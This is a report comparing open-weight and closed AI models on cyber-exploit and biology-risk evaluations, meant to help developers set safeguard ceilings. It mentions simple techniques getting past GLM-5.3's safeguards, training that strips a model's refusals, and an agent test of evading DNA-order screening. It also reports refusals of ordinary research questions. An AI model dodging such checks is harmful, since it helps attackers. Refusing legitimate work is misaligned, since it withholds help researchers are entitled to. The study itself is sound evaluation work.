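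The long attack takes place on a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with weaknesses built in. The range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched the progress of Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, compared with five on the short tasks.

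The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag for GLM-5.2 is only one Anthropic release, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart.

Still, there are good reasons to expect longer lags on long attacks. Each step on a range depends on the ones before, so a model that lacks one skill can get stuck partway, whereas on separate tasks it fails only those that need the skill. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each needing a different skill, and a model lacks only the skill for step 12. It would score 97% if tested on each skill separately, but it would complete only 11 steps of the attack, or 34%. A long attack also requires a model to follow a plan and keep track of what it has learned over millions of tokens, which short tasks barely test.

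UK AISI could not tell which of these problems stopped GLM-5.2. The difference matters for a safeguard. If the model lacks one skill, an attacker who has it can do that step by hand and let the model continue, but a model that loses track of its plan needs help throughout and is much less useful. UK AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has only a few ranges. Ten runs on one network are good evidence of how reliably a model handles that network, but not of how it would handle others.

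Kimi K3's results on the same range show how much the choice of measure matters. It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of UK AISI's full simulations.

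Kimi K3 was far behind on average progress, but it completed the entire 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If the open baseline includes whatever an attacker can eventually achieve, it included the whole attack as soon as Moonshot published the weights. One success in ten is a very uncertain estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Irregular's tests are the main evidence of how well GLM-5.3 can carry out long attacks. The company ran the model through 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. According to AsiaOne, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

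Older results from the same benchmark, CyScenarioBench, allow a closer comparison. Epoch AI collected the scores Anthropic published in June. Each score is the share of all runs that finished the scenario.

| Model | Share of runs completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | At most 23%, if Irregular ran each scenario equally often |

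The last figure is a calculation from Irregular's result. Three scenarios out of 13 is 23%, and GLM-5.3 would reach that share only if it succeeded in every run of those three. If it succeeded in one run out of five on each, its share was below 5%. GLM-5.3 therefore probably fell short of Mythos Preview on long attacks, and could be above or below Opus 4.8. The comparison is approximate because Irregular may have changed the scenarios since June.

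Irregular, a commercial tester, has some reason to keep on good terms with closed developers, because several of them use its benchmark in their own safety reports. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found, as UK AISI did, that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks.

### What a range without defenders leaves out

"The Last Ones" is a range with no security staff or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a path through it. A real network may have no such path, and every failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

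Range scores therefore can't show whether an attack would succeed before the defenders stopped it. Suppose two models both reach step 20, but the first model's actions would have raised two alerts and the second's would have raised 200. They get the same score, although a competent security team would probably catch only the second. If closed models are stealthier, range scores understate their excess. If an ordinary security team would stop both open and closed models early, much of the measured excess makes no practical difference.

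UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's complete run only that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. To measure an excess against better-defended targets, testers would need to use ranges with active defenders and record how often each model was detected.

### Mythos Preview's jump, and how far GLM-5.3 has followed

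In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of the jump is therefore quite uncertain. Many of the scores in the index came from developers' reports, and Epoch AI read some of them off published charts.

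The jump was largest in exploit development, as CAISI's July results show. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%. But on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult security puzzles, GPT-5.5 led slightly, by 70.5% to 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When UK AISI published its lags for GLM-5.2, it warned that the lags could not be used to predict whether open models would match this jump. GLM-5.3 came out a month later, and several testers have since measured it on ExploitBench.

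ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. A grading program then runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points. Full marks require arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose.

Japan's government-run AI Safety Institute also ran the benchmark, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The table gives each tester's scores as a percentage of the maximum.

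| Model | Z.ai | CAISI | Japanese institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4%, and 24% in a later report with UK AISI | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 32%, with UK AISI | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | About 61%, best of three attempts | 52.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57.2% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | – | – |

The testers' results agree well with each other and with the scores Z.ai reported for its own model. CAISI's higher figure for GLM-5.3 is expected, because CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each flaw while the Japanese institute allowed only one. GLM-5.3 scores about the same as Mythos Preview on this benchmark.

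Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September. They compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and found that both were strong at building complete exploits without human help. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos in 14%. Each model would need about 2,300 independent attempts for that two-point difference to exceed two standard errors, the usual rough test for ruling out chance.

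Anthropic has mixed interests in this comparison. It competes with Z.ai, and it restricted Mythos Preview because of the same cyber abilities, so evidence that an open model is dangerous and has weak safeguards supports its case for caution. Fasano and colleagues stress that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But a company gains little commercially by announcing that a free model nearly equals its own. The independent ExploitBench scores also support the comparison.

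GLM-5.3 has not caught up with newer closed models. Mythos 5 leads it by 23.6 points in Z.ai's published scores, and Z.ai had no reason to exaggerate a rival's lead. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, on seven of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test. In July, UK AISI and CAISI put the average for the most capable models at 20, and Kimi K3 had managed none.

All these scores come from V8 running alone. A real browser has further protections, so a high score does not mean that a model can take over somebody's computer. However, in another Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for several releases of Firefox.

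### How test settings hid GLM-5.3's ability

In the Japanese institute's first result, by contrast, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. It earned points on nine of the 41 flaws, compared with 37 for GLM-5.2.

The testers then read the records of the runs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading program on 32 of the flaws, so it would have scored zero on them however good its exploits were. The records also contained very little of its reasoning. The institute changed three scaffold settings at once to return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each step, keep newly received reasoning in the conversation and explicitly switch on the reasoning mode.

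| Model | Score before the changes | Score after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the same developer and were tested with the same settings, but the faulty settings lowered GLM-5.2's score by about half a point and GLM-5.3's by nearly eight. Testing every model under identical conditions, the usual safeguard against unfair testing, would not have caught the problem. A developer that relied on the first result would have left GLM-5.3 out of its baseline and withheld many capabilities that anyone could get by downloading that model. An evaluator can guard against this by counting the tasks on which a model submitted nothing and by investigating any new model that scores below its predecessor.

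The institute does not know which of the three changes made the difference. It also seems to have used an older score for Opus 4.8, since the 5.22 points in the October comparison match those in a report it published four weeks earlier. Opus 4.8 might also have scored higher with new settings. But GLM-5.3 also beats the higher score that CAISI measured for Opus 4.8, so its lead doesn't depend on the older score.

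GLM-5.3, like GLM-5.2, compares better when models have the same spending limit than when they have the same token limit, which matters for setting a fair budget. By the institute's figures, GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens before it first earned points on a flaw, more than either of the other models. Those tokens cost $3.70 at the prices charged, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8 to reach the same stage.

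### Why equal CyberGym scores do not mean equal ability

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Coverage such as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) presented GLM-5.3 as a rival to the best American systems. These scores can still be consistent with a lag of several months because of what CyberGym tests.

Each of its 1,507 tasks gives the model a program with a historical flaw and a description of that flaw. The model has to make the program crash, and the crash counts only if it no longer happens in the repaired version. Models don't have to search a large body of code for the flaw, decide whether it is serious, turn it into a usable attack or get past any protection. ExploitBench tests more of the work of turning a flaw into an attack, and Mythos 5 is well ahead on it.

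CyberGym is close to saturated. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the practical maximum score is below 95%. The instructions don't make it clear that a model must use the flaw described, so a model can crash the program another way and get no credit. When Anthropic counted crashes of any kind, leading models succeeded on more than 95% of the tasks. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 may therefore both be near the highest score the benchmark allows.

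The two models' CyberGym scores differ by 0.7 points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. With scores around 84%, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.3 points, so even the order of the two models could be due to chance. Z.ai ran its own test under generous conditions, with maximum reasoning effort and no time limit, according to its model card. Axios reports that the company had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. This training may have improved the model's real ability, but it could easily have raised its CyberGym score by more.

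An open model can tie with the current closed model and still lag behind. Mythos Preview had already come close to the maximum score on CyberGym in April, and GLM-5.3 reached that level about four months later. Mythos 5 had little room to score higher on this benchmark, however much better it was.

That leaves open which model is better at finding unknown flaws. In June, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for this skill, and the evidence from real use is hard to interpret. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies and other defenders through Project Glasswing, and reports of serious flaws in the software of 21 organisations then rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools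 had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. CyberGym measures neither skill. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* cites a figure from the CyberGym paper, in which people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed nine new flaws, or about one flaw for every 84 crashes. A model that could do this sorting itself would save both defenders and attackers most of that work.

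### How remembered code affects the results

In Irregular's test with planted flaws, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that the testers examined. Pogorelec reports that it gave the model an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already made in others. The model might therefore have succeeded in some of these runs without the remembered code.

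The figure therefore gives a range for the model's real ability. If GLM-5.3 found 50 planted flaws and memory played a part in 40 of them, it would have found between 10 and 50 in code it had never seen, which is too wide a range for setting a ceiling.

Closed models also use remembered code, so part of the error may cancel out in a comparison. Suppose a closed model finds 70 flaws and an open model finds 50, a measured excess of 20. If each model found 20 of its flaws from memory, the true excess is still 20. If the closed model found 10 from memory and the open model found 30, the true excess is 40, twice the measured excess.

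ExploitBench and CyberGym have a related weakness, because they use flaws that are already public. The Japanese institute warns that models may have read analyses, fixes or finished exploits for those flaws during training. But memory probably doesn't explain all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, because the two models share a base model and so learned from the same pretraining text. The improvement came from later training, which could have included similar flaws, but it looks more like new skill than better recall.

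Whether to correct for memory depends on what the safeguard is meant to restrict. Many attackers use published flaws against unpatched computers, and a model that remembers an old exploit helps them, so remembered knowledge should count toward the open baseline for that kind of attack. It should not count when measuring how well models find unpublished flaws.

### Differences firm enough to set a ceiling by

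GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits for known flaws than Opus 4.8, the model that answers flagged exploit requests in place of Claude Fable 5.2. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced of five levels on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8. It reached at least the middle level on 31 flaws, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8. For this kind of work, Anthropic's safeguard therefore withholds some help that anyone could get by downloading an open model. Opus 4.8 may still do better on a few flaws, but only a task-by-task comparison would show this.

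Mythos 5's lead over GLM-5.3 in exploit development is also large enough to rely on. Based on the evidence up to October, a ceiling for exploit development could reasonably be set at about the level of Mythos Preview, which is well above Opus 4.8 and well below Mythos 5.

The testers agree that closed models are ahead of open ones on long attacks, but they don't agree on how far. Their agreement is enough to justify restricting requests to carry out a whole attack, but not to determine how many steps of an attack a safeguard should allow. It is also unclear whether Opus 4.8 is better or worse than GLM-5.3 at long attacks, so nobody can say whether the current fallback is too strict or too loose for such requests.

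No measured difference in finding flaws is reliable enough to base a restriction on. Equal CyberGym scores suggest that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5, and the increase in reported flaws suggests that it is worse, but neither is proof. A developer that restricts flaw-finding therefore has to justify this by the possible harm rather than by a measured excess. Anthropic has let Fable search source code for flaws since version 5.1, which is at least consistent with this evidence.

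These conclusions could already be out of date. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after all the tests described here, and closed models have improved too. Anthropic's best score on CyScenarioBench more than doubled between Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anyone setting a cyber ceiling now should first, at least, run Kimi K3.1 Pro and the newest closed models on ExploitBench and a set of long attacks under the same conditions.

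## What biology comparisons have found

Closed models probably lead open-weight ones in biology, but nobody has measured the lead precisely enough to base a capability ceiling on it. Cyber evaluators can check within minutes whether an exploit works, but biology evaluators can't directly test for the harm they worry about, which is someone making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Instead, they test separate parts of the work or use safer stand-ins.

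### What the tests measure

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Whether a model knows what specialists know | Whether anyone could put the answer to use |
| Troubleshooting | Whether it can work out why an experiment failed | Whether a novice would describe the failure properly and follow the advice |
| Agent tasks | Whether it can complete design and analysis work on a computer | Most of the physical work |
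| Trials with people | Whether people do better with the model than without it | The real pathogen, and a group that keeps trying for years |

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from new biotechnology. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, including tacit knowledge, which people usually learn at the bench rather than from books. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public benchmarks that AI developers use most. Even virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

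SecureBio also runs a knowledge test, World Class Biology, with 96 questions that only a handful of people in the world could be expected to answer. In its ABC-Bench, a model works as an agent on three tasks, including writing a program for a laboratory robot.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. They fall short partly because they test the stages separately. In cyber, UK AISI's 32-step network attack tests many of the stages together. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that no single biological test does the same, and calls the help that models give in biology "more ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". A model could remove most of the difficulty from one stage and none from the next, and a project needs every essential stage to succeed.

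### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

The fullest early comparison with open models came from OpenAI in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

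The model was first rewarded for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, it was then trained to use a web browser while answering questions from public and internal data sets, and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it was trained on 264 security puzzles.

The open baselines in biology were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed baseline was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests.

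| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Within noise of all three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly higher | Lower |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. SecureBio's outside tests had similar results. On average across four tests, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

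The exception is the test in the last row of the table, on which even the ordinary gpt-oss beat the open models. OpenAI had experts write this test from protocols they had used themselves and that could not be found online, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The result may be another case of the public-and-private pattern, in which older tests overstate some models' abilities, but OpenAI may also have unintentionally favoured its own model when it designed the test.

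The comparison was also uneven because only gpt-oss got the extra training. A determined attacker could have made the open baselines stronger, so gpt-oss probably added less capability than the comparison measured.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so their results could not show whether it exceeded other open models. Extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level puzzles by a small amount that could be chance, and the score stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave hints, so the test without hints could not measure a difference between models either.

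Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an evaluator with a small budget should start there. Although OpenAI had roughly halved several biology data sets in pretraining, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability predicted. Stricter filtering can have a larger effect, as UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found for protein models, but further training may undo that effect.

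All these models are long out of date, and open models released since are far more capable, so the scores don't show how large the excess is today. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small additions could bring open models to a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

### What testers have measured since

UK AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models covered only cyber. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave a long, wrong protocol would look more dangerous on that test than one that gave a short, correct protocol. The result describes GLM-5.2's safeguards and can't be used to estimate how far it lags behind closed models in biology.

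SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on both cyber and biology tasks and, according to The Next Web, found it "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This is the most direct recent evidence that the biological lag is short, but it is limited because one phrase describes both domains. That phrase would be consistent with a lag in biology twice as long as the lag in cyber, or half as long.

Better evidence about which models are ahead comes from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, which compared it with leading open and closed models. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested. On three other written tests, only closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher. So the best open models SecureBio had tested by then were behind GPT-5.5 on all four tests. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later.

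*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a much smaller comparison from September. An expert molecular biologist asked each model to research how one laboratory technique works, then graded the reports.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 |
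| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | – |

This comparison used one question and one grader. Changing Kimi K3's effort setting moved its grade by ten points, as much as the difference between the open models and Opus 5. Still, Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests in place of Claude Fable 5.2, and on this question it did no better than an open model that anyone can download. Fable 5.2 would not answer the question, although it was an ordinary one for a research biologist.

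SecureBio's public dashboard is the most promising source for a proper measure of the lag between open and closed models in biology. SecureBio runs models from nine companies through the same tests with identical settings, and combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index using the same method as Epoch AI's index. An evaluator could use the index to find which older closed model the best open model matches in biology. The index would have the weaknesses of any latent scale, and its quality is limited by that of the tests it combines.

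### When the closed model will not take the test

Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish running its cyber benchmark on it, whereas GLM-5.2 never refused. An outside laboratory can therefore test an open model thoroughly on its own machines but may get almost no results from a closed one. SaferAI's estimate of a lag behind Opus 4.7 in cyber presumably relies on the tasks Opus did attempt, or on scores from elsewhere.

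Leaving out the refused questions does not solve this. Suppose a closed model refuses 40% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right. Its score on the whole test could be anything from 42% to 82%. If an open model scores 60% on the whole test, the closed one could be anywhere from 18 points behind to 22 points ahead. The refused questions are also likely to be the most sensitive ones, which are the ones a ceiling has to cover.

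Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on human pathogens, but still had one of the highest scores because SecureBio scored it only on the few it answered. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the same test. A fairer method would compare two models only on the questions both answered, and report how many questions that leaves.

Counting refusals as failures can miss help that the model gave while refusing. When GPT-5.5 declined one of the ABC-Bench tasks, it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On some protein-design tasks, it said it could not help, then completed part of the work and presented it as a safer alternative. Graders need to score what the model produced, even if it first said it would not help.

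The only full remedy for refusals is access to a version of the model without safeguards, and switching off the classifiers may not be enough. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra still refused every request in SecureBio's test of whether an agent can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. To measure ability on that test, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) used a variant OpenAI calls "railfree", which has neither the classifiers nor the biological refusal training. CAISI kept refusal training on when it compared closed models with GLM-5.2. This had little effect on the cyber results, but in biology it could hide most of what a closed model can do.

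OpenAI gave SecureBio this access three weeks before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Most outside laboratories have no such arrangement, so any biological excess a developer reports will depend on its own tests or on testers it has chosen to give access.

### Tests too easy to separate the models

Even with full access, a test can hide an excess if models already score near the maximum, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

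| Model | GPQA Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 91.4% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 40.7% |

Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.2 by 35.8 points on ExploitBench, about 25 times the standard error of the difference. On GPQA, it leads by 1.5 points, about half a standard error. This small lead does not mean the two models are equally good at science, because GLM-5.2 failed only 8.6% of the questions and no model could lead it by more than that.

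The same advantage looks smaller as scores approach 100%. Suppose a closed model has twice the open model's odds of answering any question correctly. If the open model scores 50%, the closed one will score 67%, a gap of 17 points. If the open model scores 95%, the closed one will score 97.4%, a gap of 2.4 points that a few faulty questions could hide.

Comparing models with experts sets another, lower ceiling on the differences that can be measured. Zhang notes that in the gpt-oss study, the best open and closed models all scored within five points of the estimated expert score on the tacit-knowledge test. Checking only whether each model had reached expert level would not distinguish them. SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on its virology test, above every expert who took it, but a model twice as good would get the same percentile.

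Raw VCT scores can still distinguish models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November, nine points above GPT-5.5 in April. It scored nearly the same when SecureBio ran a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so clever guessing probably does not explain the result. But GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two of the other tests, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in ability.

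A gap between two models is hard to interpret when both score far above the experts, whose baseline on VCT is 21.6%. If an open model scored 50% and a closed one 60%, the extra ten points might be of no use to a novice, or they might include the one question on which a real project would get stuck. Only results by question, or at least by stage of work, could show which.

### Newer tests of agents

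Agent tasks leave more room for higher scores, and a computer can often grade them. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, sometimes beating the published tool. On the test of DNA-order checks, it scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

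Testers could run the best open-weight models on these tests without asking anyone's permission, so the tests could give biology something closer to cyber's ExploitBench. Their results would also be easier to sort by task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that models were strongest, and beat the experts, on well-documented work that consisted mostly of code. They were closer to the experts' level on work that needed biological creativity. A closed model's excess may be concentrated in this creative work, where open models can't simply follow published instructions.

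OpenAI has moved towards testing everyday laboratory work with BioBasicsBench, 100 tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that routine work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures tend to miss. BioBasicsBench is therefore a better proxy for useful help, though its tasks provide little evidence about misuse itself.

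Outsiders cannot run some of the other new tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two internal OpenAI evaluations. One asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Keeping the results private prevents models from learning them in training, but only OpenAI can then run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 on the same questions. With 21 cases, even a difference of 20 percentage points between two models could easily be chance.

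### Trials with people

Trials with people give the most relevant evidence because they measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025.

In one randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The three core tasks were the main measure of success.

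Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest decrease in success and more than a doubling. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, so a small benefit seems more likely than none.

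*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the study's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Many readers had taken the study's result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among those who had a chance of succeeding was up to 41%, compared with an apparent 21%.

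Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. Better advice does not guarantee that a beginner will carry it out correctly, but a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift, so the 2025 result is only weak evidence that current models are harmless when novices use them.

For an excess-only safeguard, the trial has a more basic limitation, which is that nobody in it used an open-weight model. It compared closed models with the internet. So did *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tested a model before its release with 527 teams of non-experts, recruited from more than 7,000 people invited, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The excess would need a further group:

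excess uplift = success rate with the closed model ÷ success rate with the open model

If a closed model makes success 1.4 times as likely as the internet alone, and an open model makes it 1.3 times as likely, the closed model's excess uplift is only about 1.08 (1.4 divided by 1.3). A safeguard based on the 1.4 figure would include uplift that anyone can get by downloading the open model.

A trial comparing a closed model with a good open one would have to be very large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 7%, it would need about 2,200 people in each group. Detecting the widest gap Hong and colleagues found on a single task, 55% against 69%, would take about 200 people in each group. The difference between the closed and open models is probably smaller than either of these gaps.

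A randomised trial would also finish too late. In medical AI research, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about the four to seven months seen in cyber, an open model will usually have caught up with a closed one before a trial of the closed model is published. The models that Hong and colleagues tested had probably lost their lead over open ones within a year.

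Trials on a computer are quicker than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices questions and tasks from eight benchmarks, including VCT and ABC-Bench. Ten people did the written tests and 47 did the programming and agent tasks, usually one each. Adding a group that uses the best open-weight model would be fairly cheap and would show whether novices can extract the extra knowledge in a closed model. This comparison would not test laboratory work, where much of the difficulty may lie.

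Experts are also a concern, and trials with them have given inconsistent results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.82 times for experts using Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for those using Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. If uplift can fall from one version to the next while general ability rises, an open model's general ability is a poor guide to the uplift it gives.

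### How far this can support a ceiling

The evidence in biology is good enough to set a lower limit on what open models can do. An open-weight model answers more than 90% of graduate-level science questions correctly, and open models answer routine research questions without refusing. A safeguard that blocks textbook biology or an explanation of a common laboratory method therefore withholds almost nothing that is hard to get elsewhere. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August, which is consistent with this, although the company did not justify the change by what open models can do.

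Above that level, it is clearer that closed models lead than by how much. Closed models led on SecureBio's four written tests in April, and in the summer SaferAI estimated that open models lagged by a few months. Neither result shows which tasks only a closed model can do. In exploit development, testers' scores agree closely enough for a developer to choose a level between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 and justify it, but no one could do that today for virology.

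More testing would fix part of this. Running the best open-weight models and a railfree closed model on the same agent tasks, and reporting results for each task, would take weeks and might reveal a usable difference in computer-based work such as protein design. Experts would still have to judge the link from that work to a weapon, because nobody can test the whole chain. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected that ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible".

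The published evidence doesn't show whether Opus 5 is better or worse than the best open models at the tasks that matter most. Anthropic's current biology ceiling may therefore let attackers get help that open models can't provide, or block researchers from help they could get by downloading an open model.

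## Setting the ceiling and testing the safeguard

Every measured excess has some error, so a developer should set the ceiling according to how large that error is and whether setting it too high or too low would do more harm. Testers then have to check whether the safeguard holds the model to that ceiling and how much it hinders legitimate users.

### The error of a difference

Suppose a laboratory runs 70 tasks several times each on a closed model and an open-weight baseline, and records each model's success rate on each task. The closed model averages 62% and the baseline 48%, so the measured excess is 14 points. Each model's task scores typically lie about 40 points from its average (a standard deviation of 0.40).

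Another 70 tasks would have given slightly different averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate this uncertainty. The standard error of one model's score is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

0.40 ÷ √70 = 0.048, or 4.8 points

If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

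√(4.8² + 4.8²) = 6.8 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That gives 14 ± 13.3, or about 1 to 27 points, which is nearly useless for setting a ceiling.

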